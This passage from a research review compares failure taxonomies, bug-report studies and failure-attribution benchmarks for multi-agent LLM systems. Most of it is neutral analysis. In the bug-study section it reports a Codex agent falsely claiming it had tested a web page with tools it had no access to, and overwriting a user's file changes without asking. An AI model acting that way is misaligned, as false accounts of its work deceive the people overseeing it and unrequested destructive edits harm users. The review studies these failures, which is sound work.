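Reading traces is slow, so Cemri and colleagues had a language model label the full dataset of 1,642 traces. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.77, which is good enough for the common modes but may not be for the rare ones. If the model wrongly added a label to 1% of the traces, the 16 false cases could be a large part of a rare mode's total. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested off-the-shelf models on whole debates between agents and found that they sometimes recognized broad categories but did especially badly on specific errors. MAST's category totals are therefore probably more reliable than the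 share of any single mode.

The traces come from seven multi-agent frameworks working on programming, math and general assistant tasks. The models include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. The newest of these dates from early 2025, so the shares were measured on systems several generations behind current ones.

### The 14 modes

These are the shares in the October 2025 version:

| Category | Failure mode | What the annotator sees | Share of labels |
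|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent violates a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | 1.3 Step repetition | An agent repeats work that is already complete | 15.7% |
| | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent continues as if recent messages did not exist | 2.8% |
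| | 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue starts over and loses its progress | 2.2% |
| | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| | 2.3 Task derailment | The work drifts away from its goal | 7.4% |
| | 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has useful information but does not pass it on | 0.85% |
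| | 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent sent | 1.9% |
| | 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action differs from its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | The system skips all or part of a check | 8.2% |
| | 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check takes place but misses the error | 9.1% |

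Many writers quote a different split of 42%, 37% and 21% for the three categories, which comes from an earlier version of the paper that covered about 200 tasks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (June 2026) still used it. The category shares are similar in the two versions, but the shares for individual failure modes differ more. For example, the share for failing to ask for clarification fell from 11.65% to 6.8%.

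The percentages are shares of labels, not of runs. One run of ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, has at least nine of the 14 labels. A run with nine labels counts nine times as much as a run with one, so the table does not show that 44% of runs fail because of system design.

### Sorting the modes by kind of failure

MAST's categories do not separate component faults from interface mismatches, so the next table sorts the published shares with that distinction in mind. The grouping and sums are new to this report and are not findings of Cemri and colleagues.

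| Group | Modes | Share | Likely kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns in messages between agents | 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5 | 11.75% | Often an interface mismatch |
| Lost history, and instructions that an agent did not follow or recognize | 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 | 28.5% | Interface mismatch or component fault |
| Action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning | 2.6 | 13.2% | Component fault |
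| Missing or faulty checks, and stopping too early | 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 | 23.5% | Often a component fault or a missing step in the design |
| Repetition and drift | 1.3, 2.3 | 23.1% | Any of the three |

The first group alone gives the 12% figure, and adding the second gives 40%. The shares from the earlier version of the paper give 16% and 40%, so the looser figure, which counts both groups, is nearly the same in either version.

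One of MAST's examples fits the first group well. An agent that handled a phone app did not tell its supervising agent the required format for login names. The supervising agent did not ask, and gave up after several failed logins. By MAST's definitions, this single gap can produce two labels, one for withholding information and one for failing to ask.

But even the 12% is not a firm minimum. If an agent's instructions tell it to ask whenever a request is incomplete, and it guesses instead, it has broken its own specification. This could be common. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a test in which models tended to make up missing values for a tool call rather than ask the user. Similarly, an agent that fails to use a message may be at fault if the message was in its context, but not if the orchestrator had cut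 it out.

The second group is harder to sort. Suppose the shop's planning agent proposes a refund after the 14-day limit. An annotator would probably mark this as disobeying the task specification. If the limit was in the agent's context, this is a component fault. If the orchestrator dropped the limit to make room for the customer's messages, the agent never received it, and the failure is in the exchange. The MAST label would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an analyst needs the exact input the model received at that step, not just a log of the messages between agents.

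Some failures outside these two groups also involve interfaces, so 40% is not a firm maximum either. For example, the shop's checking agent sees only the price the planning agent quotes. When it approves a refund based on a misquoted price, the trace shows an incorrect verification, although the check was correct given the information it had.

Cemri and colleagues class reasoning-action mismatch as inter-agent misalignment, but it happens inside one agent, so it should be moved out of that category. An example from another collection of traces, *TRAIL* by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), shows why it can look like a communication failure. An agent wrote that it would now call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task on the screen, so the search agent received nothing. An interface worksheet would record this as a missing message caused by a fault in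 the sender. Reasoning-action mismatch makes up about two-fifths of MAST's inter-agent category, so the category's 32% overstates how much goes wrong between agents.

### Other samples and other labels

Deshpande and colleagues had four people label the errors in 148 traces. Some traces came from a manager agent and a search agent that answered research questions with OpenAI's o3-mini, and the rest came from a single agent that fixed software bugs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They found 841 errors, or nearly six per trace. Badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions together made up 42% of the errors.

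That share is partly due to the setup, because the researchers gave the bug-fixing agent extra rules, such as output length limits, to provoke errors. In one labelled error, the agent printed a whole result despite an instruction to print no more than 500 characters. The researchers rated about 44% of the errors in this group as low impact.

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for the first failure from which each of 170 failed runs never recovered, and gave each run one of nine labels. On a sample of 30 runs, the annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.89. The runs came from systems including a customer-service agent in a simulated shop, a multi-agent system that diagnoses incidents in production cloud services, and Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system. Another 45 traces came from earlier datasets, 35 of them from MAST.

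| Source | Sample | What the annotators labelled | Leading categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks | Every mode present in a trace | Repeated steps (15.7%), action contradicting reasoning (13.2%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%) |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 148 traces from one multi-agent and one single-agent system | Every error and its location | Formatting errors and non-compliance with instructions (42% together) |
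| Barke and colleagues | 170 failed runs from single-agent and multi-agent systems | The first unrecoverable failure | Misread tool output (31%), not following instructions or the plan (24%), incomplete information from the user (12%) |

(The percentages for Barke and colleagues are sums over their four groups of runs.)

The most common category in the last row, an agent misreading a tool's output, has no exact equivalent in MAST. Yet it caused the failure in a third of the 45 traces from earlier datasets, most of which came from MAST, so differences between the runs don't explain the mismatch. The choice of labels can change which cause of failure ranks first, even when researchers study many of the same systems.

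Misread output can also belong to more than one kind of failure. In an example from Barke and colleagues, a shop assistant agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, which did not match the tool's response. If the response was clear, this is a component fault. The refund agent that reads 4550 cents as $4,550 would get the same label, even though the two sides assumed different units.

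The number of failures attributed to reasoning depends on how the coding scheme classifies missing information. *ACCORD* (2026) separates reasoning failures from failures in which the agent lacked or ignored information. The agent may never have looked something up, may have overlooked the relevant field, or may have assumed a name it had never seen, such as "card_id" where the real field was "payment_card_id". The annotator blames the agent's reasoning only if the agent had observed all the necessary information. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) instead counts "insufficient context", meaning that essential information was missing from the model's input, as a type of reasoning failure. For the same traces, the second scheme would therefore attribute more failures to components and fewer to interfaces.

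The number of failures counted in a run also depends on the definition of failure. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, or 6.7 per run, because they included every point at which the agents made no progress toward a correct result. *MASIF* (2026) used a model to look for what it calls implicit failures and found 383 in 165 runs of the same system, 113 of which failed. Even if all 383 occurred in the failed runs, the rate would be only 3.4 per run. When three other models relabelled a sample of 90 traces, the labels differed mainly in where one event ended and the next began. An annotator who splits a long loop into ten failures will report a much higher share of repetition than one who counts the loop once.

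Labelling one failure per run avoids this problem, but annotators then have to agree on which failure matters most. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four categories, and agreement on the main category was still only 0.62.

### Where the taxonomies agree

All three studies in the table found that agents often fail to follow instructions. In MAST, disobeying the task or the role accounts for 13% of labels. In Barke and colleagues' sample, ignoring instructions or the agreed plan was the decisive problem in 24% of runs. Since none of these schemes records whether the instruction reached the model intact, we cannot tell from the figures whether developers should improve the model or the way the orchestrator assembles its input.

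Malformed output appears to be common but seldom makes a run fail. Deshpande and colleagues counted every error, and formatting errors were part of their largest group. Barke and colleagues examined 170 runs and found that an invalid tool call was the decisive failure in only one. One likely reason is that an invalid call produces an error message, so the agent can correct the call and try again. An agent that misreads the result of a valid call gets no error message. This fits the pattern at individual interfaces, where programs catch errors of form more easily than errors of meaning.

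Server and connection failures were also rare overall, but more common in the one production system. They ended eight runs, six of them in the cloud-incident system, where they made up 14% of the failed runs, compared with under 2% of the other 128 runs. The numbers are small, but they suggest that benchmarks understate this problem. MAST could not have measured it, because it has no label for system failures, invalid tool calls, blocked actions or requests that no tool can carry out. When Barke and colleagues ran their automated labelling on 1,022 MAST traces, 7.6% received one of these four labels. That figure is approximate, since the same tool picked the correct category only 46% to 66% of the time on runs that people had labelled.

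Several of the later taxonomies are not independent of MAST. *Repair or Resample?* took its categories from MAST, *Diagnosing with Insights* drew on it, and Barke and colleagues reused some of its traces. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence that the categories are sound than agreement among independent teams would be. Albayaydh and colleagues see the overlap between taxonomies as evidence of soundness, arguing that different teams arrived at the categories separately.

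The studies also give no reason to expect interface failures to make up a fixed share of all failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST's labels to failed runs of agents that could consult a stronger model. On a benchmark of software bugs, verification failures were common in every condition. When something other than the agent decided when to consult the advisor, there were also a substantial number of inter-agent failures, mostly because the agent ignored the advice. Agents ignored advice much less often on a customer-service benchmark. Adding an exchange between agents creates new ways to fail, such as ignoring advice, and how often these failures occur depends on the task.

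*MAESTRO* (2026) found that failure patterns also differ between models. MAST's overall shares are averages over a particular mix of frameworks, tasks and models, and a different mix would have given different shares even if every label were correct. The shop would learn more about what to repair by labelling 50 of its own failed runs than from the published averages.

### Could these labels capture an emergent interaction?

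None of MAST's 14 modes covers a failure in which every part and every exchange was within specification. An annotator would have to leave such a failure unlabelled or choose the closest visible pattern. These failures are most likely to be found under step repetition and task derailment, since both can result from agents responding to one another over many turns. Together the two modes make up 23% of the labels, but ordinary faults can also cause them. For example, the unexplained rejection in the shop's worksheet would appear in a trace as repetition, although the cause is information missing from one message.

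Annotators cannot confirm an emergent interaction from a finished trace, because testing for one requires running the parts again. Some emergent failures also span several traces. In the earlier example of the slow order database, the trace of one customer's request would show only slow replies and permitted retries. The combined load from many customers keeps the database slow, and that load is visible only when someone compares many traces from the same hour. Benchmark runs are particularly unlikely to contain such a failure, because each one normally starts from a clean state and has no other customers to compete with.

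Benchmarks also make it easy to see that a run has failed, because the task has a correct answer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied an agent system in everyday operation and collected incidents in which no task visibly failed and no alarm went off. People discovered them hours to months later. These incidents show that a collection of failed benchmark runs can miss whole classes of failure, so the absence of emergent interactions from MAST's list is very weak evidence that they are rare. The incidents do not show that emergent failures are common, because many may have been ordinary component faults that went unnoticed.

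## What do bug reports from agent software show?

Bug reports often show what a developer would have to change, whereas labelled traces usually show only how a run went wrong. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, users report problems as "issues". Many issues end in a merged fix, which is a change that the project's developers accept into the program.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines 385 faults in agent software. Between 43% and 65% of the root causes lie at a boundary between parts, depending on whether incompatible library versions count as a boundary problem. Interfaces therefore look like the main problem in these records, but bug trackers are biased toward this result because a language model's bad judgment seldom leads to a merged fix.

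### 385 faults from 40 projects

Shah and colleagues searched GitHub for AI-agent projects written in Python and kept 40 that were popular and had at least 30 issues. Keyword filters and a language model, GPT-4.1, then narrowed the records to 13,602 closed issues and merged fixes. The researchers drew a random sample of 385 and sorted the faults by hand into 34 types. They also recorded a symptom and a root cause for most of them:

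| Root cause | Faults | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data schema mismatch | 101 | 28.0% | One part produces data in a form that the next part does not accept |
| Dependency drift | 79 | 21.9% | An outside library changes or conflicts with another |
| State management complexity | 51 | 14.1% | Parts handle the shared record of the run inconsistently |
| Model interface instability | 42 | 11.6% | The rules for calling a model differ from what the code assumes |
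| Error propagation failure | 29 | 8.0% | Details of an error get lost on the way to the developer |
| Seven other causes | 59 | 16.3% | Examples are ambiguous settings and missing passwords |

The root-cause counts add up to only 361 of the 385 faults, the fault-type counts to 370 and the symptom counts to 352. The root-cause percentages are shares of 361. Depending on what caused the 24 missing faults, data schema mismatches could account for anywhere from 26% to 32% of all faults. Dependency drift could overtake them only if it caused nearly all of those 24.

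Shah and colleagues interpret the two leading causes as broken contracts between the output a model generates and the fixed rules of conventional software. Some of their examples do not fit this description:

- In Haystack, a framework for building search and question-answering systems, a function returned an empty value. The next part expected a fixed group of values and crashed.
- AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent systems, used a setting called "request_timeout" when it contacted OpenAI's models. An update to OpenAI's software removed support for the setting, and the requests failed.
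- CrewAI, another multi-agent framework, relied on a library that does not run on Windows, so Windows users could not install it.

All three problems occur between components, but none involves bad output from a language model. The empty value in Haystack came from ordinary code. Model output causes some of the faults in the sample, such as malformed arguments in a tool call, but the published counts do not show how many.

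The 43% figure combines data schema mismatches, model interface instability and unstable outside services. Adding dependency drift raises it to 65%. An interface FMEA of a running pipeline would probably miss most of the dependency problems, because a library conflict often stops the program from being installed. Some of the other boundary faults are also component faults by the definitions used here. For example, the Haystack function broke its specification if the specification promised a group of values, but the two parts were mismatched if it allowed an empty value.

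The study provides little evidence about how often agents call tools incorrectly. Its "Tool invocation" category covers only 11 faults. The broader group has 62, but these include wrong file paths, missing passwords and faulty logs.

### What the association rules and the survey add

Shah and colleagues also looked for rules linking labels that tend to occur together. A rule's "confidence" is the share of faults with one label that also have the other. The strongest rule links installation errors to dependency drift, with a confidence of 93% (26 of 28 faults). This is almost true by definition, since conflicting libraries are a standard reason installations fail. A more useful rule is that half of the 24 faults with abnormal agent behavior, such as repeated steps or forgotten context, had a root cause in how the software managed state.

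These rules can mislead a developer who uses them in reverse, to infer the fault from the error. Of the faults labelled "structured data error", 61% appeared as data and validation errors, but these faults account for only 28 of the 80 data and validation errors (35%). The cause of such an error is therefore more likely to be a different type of fault. The rules are also based on labels that the same researchers assigned to the same reports, so they show which labels coincide but cannot establish that one fault led to another.

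In a later survey, 145 developers gave the fault types an average relevance of 3.97 out of 5, and about 84% said the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. This supports the list of faults but not the percentages, because the survey asked about relevance rather than frequency. Developers rated faults involving tools and outside services highest, at 4.04 on average, and infrastructure faults lowest, at 3.93, although the sample contained 155 infrastructure faults and only 62 involving tools and outside services.

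Developers' written comments suggest two kinds of failure that the sample may have missed. One developer described many failures as "cases where the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong." Another considered coordination between agents the biggest problem in multi-agent systems. Shah and colleagues accept that the taxonomy may need to treat both kinds of failure more clearly.

### Why bug trackers favor the interface answer

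Suppose the shop's pipeline pays 100 wrong refunds in a month. In 90 cases the model misjudges the policy, and in 10 it reads cents as dollars. A developer can fix the unit error with one merged code change. The shop might deal with the misjudgments by switching to a better model, which leaves no fix in the project's records. A researcher who counted merged fixes would then find one interface mismatch and no component faults, even though the model's misjudgments caused 90% of the wrong refunds.

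The choice of projects adds to this bias. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications. Frameworks mainly connect models, tools and databases from different suppliers, so many of their bugs will concern those connections. Shah and colleagues also tried to remove reports that nobody could reproduce. That is reasonable for conventional software, but a mistake that a model makes in one run out of 20 can easily lead to a report that developers cannot reproduce.

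Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, provide a way to estimate the effect of counting only merged fixes. They collected 255 bugs that appeared only when a model responded in a particular way and the surrounding code handled the response badly. The bugs came from two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. A bug did not need a fix to enter the sample, so we can compare the reported bugs with the ones that developers fixed in code:

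| What the model did | Reported bugs | Bugs with a merged fix | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a tool or argument name that does not exist | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Broke the expected message format | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| Gave a tool unexpected argument values | 62 | 22 | 35% |
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | 11 | 16% |
| Made a false claim, for example about its own work | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Acted validly, but the surrounding code could not cope | 23 | 2 | 9% |
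| Returned nothing, or the context window overflowed | 23 | 3 | 13% |

The bugs in the first three rows mostly concern the form of a message or tool call. They make up 48% of the reported bugs but 73% of those with a merged fix. Ignored instructions and false claims make up 34% of the reports but only 19% of the fixes. Counting only merged fixes would therefore make problems of form look much more common than they are in the reports.

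The second-to-last row is an exception to this pattern, because developers merged fixes for only 2 of the 23 bugs even though the fault lies in the surrounding code. Some bugs probably remain unfixed because they are hard to repair or reproduce, whichever part is responsible.

One Codex bug shows how a record of code fixes can miss a failure. The agent overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking, and the user suggested that Codex check the file's version before editing it. A developer at OpenAI replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." If a later model stopped overwriting users' changes, the improvement would not appear as a change to Codex's code.

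Even the 255 reports are a selective sample, because someone had to notice each problem, and users who accept a wrong answer don't report it. In 108 of the reports, the agent seemed to work normally but gave a wrong result without any error message. In one case, Codex said it had tested a web page with tools it had no access to, and the user could discover this only by comparing that account with the record of tool calls.

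### Do other bug studies agree?

Other studies also find many problems at boundaries, but they disagree about their share of the total. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examined 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks, including AutoGen and CrewAI. It excluded failures in which the code worked as intended but the model performed badly. It still attributed 52% of the bugs to general programming faults, such as an unhandled special case or a wrong value, and only 22% to causes specific to agents.

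Four of their categories clearly concern an exchange: incompatibilities with models, misuse of other software's functions, settings that never reach their destination, and errors in converting data for storage or transfer. Together these make up 20% of the bugs, or 29% if dependency faults are included. The corresponding figures from Shah and colleagues are 43% and 65%.

Much of this difference could come from the labels. Shah and colleagues would classify a crash on an unexpected empty value as a data schema mismatch, which emphasizes the disagreement between two parts. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues use, the same bug could count as a missing check, a general programming fault named for the code that a developer has to add.

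Some bugs count as mismatches under any classification scheme. In SmolAgents, another of the five frameworks, a manager agent had instructions to delegate work using an argument called "request", but the function that received the work required one called "task", so the delegation failed. The instructions and the function each made sense separately, and changing one word fixed the problem.

In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,268 posts and code snippets from people who build agents with these frameworks. Most came from Stack Overflow, and the study excluded projects that belong to the frameworks' own developers. Logic bugs, such as a missing condition or a function that does not suit the task, were the most common type. Incorrect data formats caused only 2.2% of the Stack Overflow bugs, compared with the 28% that Shah and colleagues attribute to data schema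 mismatches.

The categories differ here too, because Islam and colleagues count passing plain text to a function that requires structured data as misuse of that function rather than as a format error. Such invalid arguments account for 9.7% of the Stack Overflow bugs, so adding them to the format errors gives about 12%. The rest of the gap may reflect a real difference between building a framework and using one, but we cannot separate that from the remaining differences in the studies' labels.

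| Study | Main sample | Largest category | Dependency problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 385 faults, mostly from frameworks and libraries | Data schema mismatches (28%) | 22% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 409 fixed bugs from frameworks | General programming faults (52%) | 9% |
| Islam and colleagues | 951 Stack Overflow posts by agent builders | Logic bugs (23%) | 14% |

All three studies find a substantial number of dependency problems. These are easier to classify than data mismatches because the fix is usually to change a version number or replace a library. Taraghi and colleagues' classification of MCP server bug reports gives stronger evidence of interface failures, but the purpose of an MCP server is to connect other programs.

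The selection effect removes many of the model's own mistakes from bug reports but leaves both interface mismatches and ordinary programming errors, so interface mismatches are not necessarily the majority. Which category is larger depends largely on how researchers label code that fails to handle its input.

### Is this a new pattern?

Engineers found many interface faults long before language models. *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) cites an earlier study by Perry and Evangelist in which 68% of the faults in a large system were interface faults. It also cites work by Basili and Perricone on a medium-sized system, where interface faults were the largest class at 39%. The share of interface faults in agent software ranges from 20% to 65%, which overlaps with these earlier figures, although the definitions differ.

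Perry and Stieg's own survey gives a less one-sided picture. They asked developers at AT&T about design and coding faults in a system of at least a million lines. The most common were problems with the functions inside a module (25%), followed by complex interfaces (11%) and unexpected dependencies on other parts of the system (8%).

Their data have a selection effect too. AT&T's tracker recorded faults only from the testing phase onward, and developers resolved earlier problems informally. This probably raises the share of interface faults, because a programmer can often find a mistake inside one module while writing it, but a mismatch between modules may not appear until someone runs them together.

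Fault counts can also understate how much time repairs take. At AT&T, 38% of the unexpected dependencies took more than five days to fix, compared with 14% of the faults in a module's internal functions. None of the three agent studies in the table weights its categories by repair time, so a category with few bugs may still take up much of the developers' time.

Spacecraft software shows how the answer can change with the depth of the investigation. A 2017 summary of Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993) describes 87 safety-related errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's, all found during integration and system testing. Lutz first classified the errors by what was wrong with the program. Functions that behaved incorrectly made up 52% of the errors for Voyager and 47% for Galileo, and interface faults were a separate category.

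Lutz traced most of the incorrect functions to misunderstood or missing requirements, and the interface faults overwhelmingly to poor communication between teams. An error within one component can therefore occur because the programmer never received the necessary information. Similarly, in a NASA (2013) review of spacecraft software, most of 130 root causes involved a poor understanding of a function or an interface rather than a coding error. The review counted functions and interfaces together, so it does not show which was more common.

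Shah and colleagues conclude that failures in agent systems differ fundamentally from those in traditional software, but they did not apply their labels to a sample of traditional software. Existing comparisons suggest considerable continuity. For example, Islam and colleagues found that misuse of other software's functions caused 14.5% of the agent bugs on Stack Overflow, and they cite a figure of 17% for open-source C programs.

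Chen and colleagues give the best indication of how many bugs in agent software are of a new kind. They read 3,037 bug reports that involved a call to a language model and had attracted enough discussion to analyze. Only 8.4% depended on what the model wrote in response. The rest included problems that conventional software also has, such as broken network connections. The 8.4% is a share of reported bugs, and the share of failures in everyday use could be much higher.

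Some of the bugs in that 8.4% are also familiar. In one, a model wrote a short description of a code change and put part of it between backticks, which programmers often use around code. Gemini-CLI passed the description to a program that treats text between backticks as a command, so that part disappeared. This kind of error is decades old, and programmers usually prevent it by marking the text as data before passing it on.

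A less familiar problem arises when the receiver is a language model. AutoGen sometimes sent several sets of standing instructions in one request. Gemini 2.0 Flash responded only to the last set, and AutoGen's developers fixed this by merging the sets before sending them. A conventional program with a strict input format would more likely have rejected the request, making the mismatch easier to find.

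The surrounding code also determines what happens after a model makes a mistake. When a model gave a tool unexpected arguments, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 reported bugs. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model to try again, and 13 of its 29 bugs became loops of repeated attempts. 5 of CrewAI's 7 bugs produced a raw error message instead of a normal result. An analyst therefore cannot copy the effects column of an FMEA from one framework to another, even if both use the same model and tools.

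## Can a failure be assigned to one part or one interface?

Comparing the number of component faults with the number of interface mismatches requires deciding where each failure happened. Many failures have a clear location, but sometimes no step meets the standard definition of a cause, and sometimes several do. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 expert-labelled failures and considered the label uncertain in 14 of them.

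### What makes an error decisive?

Failure attribution means deciding which agent and which step of a failed trace caused the failure. The usual definition is counterfactual. A step is a decisive error if replacing it with the right action, and rerunning the pipeline from there with everything before it unchanged, makes the run succeed.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal version. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run after a correction to agent *i*'s action at step *t*. The decisive errors are then the set

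$$C(\tau) = \{(i,t) : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0\}$$

If correcting any one of several steps would make a failed run succeed, the "earliest" rule takes the first of those steps as the cause. Suppose the shop's planning agent miscounts the days since delivery at step 2 and therefore refuses a valid refund at step 3. Correcting the count would make the run succeed, but so would replacing the refusal with an approval. The rule selects the miscount, which is the original error.

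Under this definition, the actions after the correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this repairs every later mistake too, so the first mistake in a run always counts as decisive, even if it is harmless. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the test as a rerun from the corrected step, in which later mistakes can happen again.

### Two errors that each ruin the run

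Suppose the shop owes a customer $45.50. At step 2 the planning agent misreads the price as $54.50, and at step 4 it enters a stranger's account number. Each error recurs on a rerun unless someone corrects it.

| Correction | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $54.50 to a stranger | Failure |
| Step 2 only | $45.50 to a stranger | Failure |
| Step 4 only | $54.50 to the customer | Failure |
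| Both | $45.50 to the customer | Success |

No single correction makes the run succeed, so no error is decisive and the "earliest" rule has none to select. Under the literal version of the definition, step 2 would be decisive, because correcting it also corrects step 4.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to cover such cases. If no single correction is enough, the cause is the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This requires a score for partial success, since neither correction changes the result of a pass-or-fail test. If the score is money lost, the cause is Step 4, because the shop loses $9 when the account is corrected, but loses $45.50 and still has to pay the customer when the price is corrected. If the shop counted correct fields instead, the two steps would tie.

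*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 81.1% of 143 traces in TRAIL, the collection by Deshpande and colleagues, have more than one labelled error. Some of these errors would not have ruined the run alone, but anyone who attributes a failure to a single step has to choose among them.

### An exchange that either side could have repaired

In another row of the shop's worksheet, the planning agent's handoff omits an earlier refund of $20, and the checking agent approves the full $45.50. The run would have succeeded if the planning agent had mentioned the refund or if the checking agent had asked about earlier refunds, so both steps are decisive. The sender always acts before the receiver, so the "earliest" rule assigns every such failure to the sender, even if the shop had made the checking agent responsible for asking.

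If neither agent's instructions mentioned earlier refunds, then both agents followed their instructions, and the failure is an interface mismatch. But the definition allows only an agent and a step as the answer, so an annotator would have to record the mismatch as one agent's mistake.

Attribution can instead be biased away from tools. Jin and colleagues consider only the model's actions as possible causes. If the order tool returns 4550 without a unit and the planning agent reads it as dollars, the tool's record can't count as the cause, so the failure is assigned to the planning agent.

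Ma and colleagues describe a similar case from a real run of Magentic-One. The orchestrator, which is also an agent in this system, told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting that the control was missing. Ma and colleagues concluded that both agents had failed and that blaming either one alone would be inappropriate.

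*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes a run that violated a requirement for a five-minute walk, where the fault could lie with either the orchestrator or the agent that carried out the search. The paper's attribution method, CHIEF, uses a rule to decide some such cases. It assigns the failure to the planner if the planner keeps issuing the same command despite error messages, and to the other agent if that agent keeps failing while the planner tries sensible alternatives. The rule is reasonable, but it never assigns the failure to both.

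A repair can sometimes be made in a third place, the exchange between sender and receiver. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an experiment that took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were presented this way. The way the orchestrator labels a message can therefore affect whether the receiver catches an error, even if the sender and receiver stay the same.

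### How well do experts and models locate failures?

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that answered research questions. An algorithm generated all of the systems except Magentic-One, which was built by hand. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labeling the failures. Each was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they discussed these until they agreed. The dataset therefore has one answer per failure, even where the experts were initially uncertain.

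Agent-level accuracy is how often a method names the right agent, and step-level accuracy is how often it names the exact step. With GPT-4o, the best method for agents reached 53.5% and the best method for steps 14.2%. Random choice would get about 21% and 12% on the same averages, so the step-level result was barely better than chance. Methods from 2026 do considerably better:

| Method | Agent-level, hand-built | Agent-level, generated | Step-level, hand-built | Step-level, generated |
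|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole trace at once (2025) | 54% | 53% | 4% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 34% | 31% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step (2026) | – | – | 19% | 32% |
| CHIEF, in its developers' test (2026) | 78% | 77% | 29% | 52% |
| CHIEF, rerun by Jin and colleagues (2026) | – | – | 24% | 40% |
| ReCast (2026) | – | – | 33% | 45% |

ReCast trains a small network on another model's internal activations to recognize the step that caused a failure. The two CHIEF rows differ by up to 12 points. Jin and colleagues ran CHIEF with DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the choice of model may explain part of the gap. They did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may be more accurate.

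Even so, the best methods name the wrong step in about half or more of failures. Methods are much more accurate at identifying the responsible agent, but this is less useful for telling component failures from interface failures. An agent may act dozens of times in a run, and knowing that it was responsible does not show whether it misread a clear message or received an unclear one.

Jin and colleagues also tested ReCast on *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of 220 failed traces with much fuller records of each run. ReCast found the labelled step in 36% of the failures from one system and 27% of those from Magentic-One, so fuller records alone evidently do not solve the problem.

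Accuracy is far higher when researchers plant the error. Who&When Pro does this by replaying a run up to some point and then injecting one mistake, and ReCast reached 91.4% on it. Part of this accuracy comes from training on traces from the same benchmark. The traces are also easier, since random choice gets 26%. But GPT-5.6 Luna had no such training and still scored 64%, twice its result on the generated systems in Who&When. Researchers know the location of an error they injected, but many natural failures may not have a known location.

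The review by Ma and colleagues supports this explanation. On the 15 cases they considered clear, GPT-5 found the labelled step 53% of the time, compared with 7% on the 14 uncertain ones. For GPT-4o the figures were 44% and 24%. They gave three reasons for the uncertainty, and some cases had more than one:

- In 9 cases, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own errors.
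- In 7 cases, they could find no clear error at the labelled step.
- In 5 cases, the problem lay in the coordination between agents.

### Does each failure have one right answer?

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that a failure often cannot be assigned to one part or one interface. Their benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 traces from 121 multi-agent configurations. Three experts independently marked every step they considered a failure, gave a reason, and described what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

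Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. These cases appear to be only the marked steps, since the three percentages above imply an average disagreement of 56% across those steps. Including the steps that nobody marked would make agreement look much higher.

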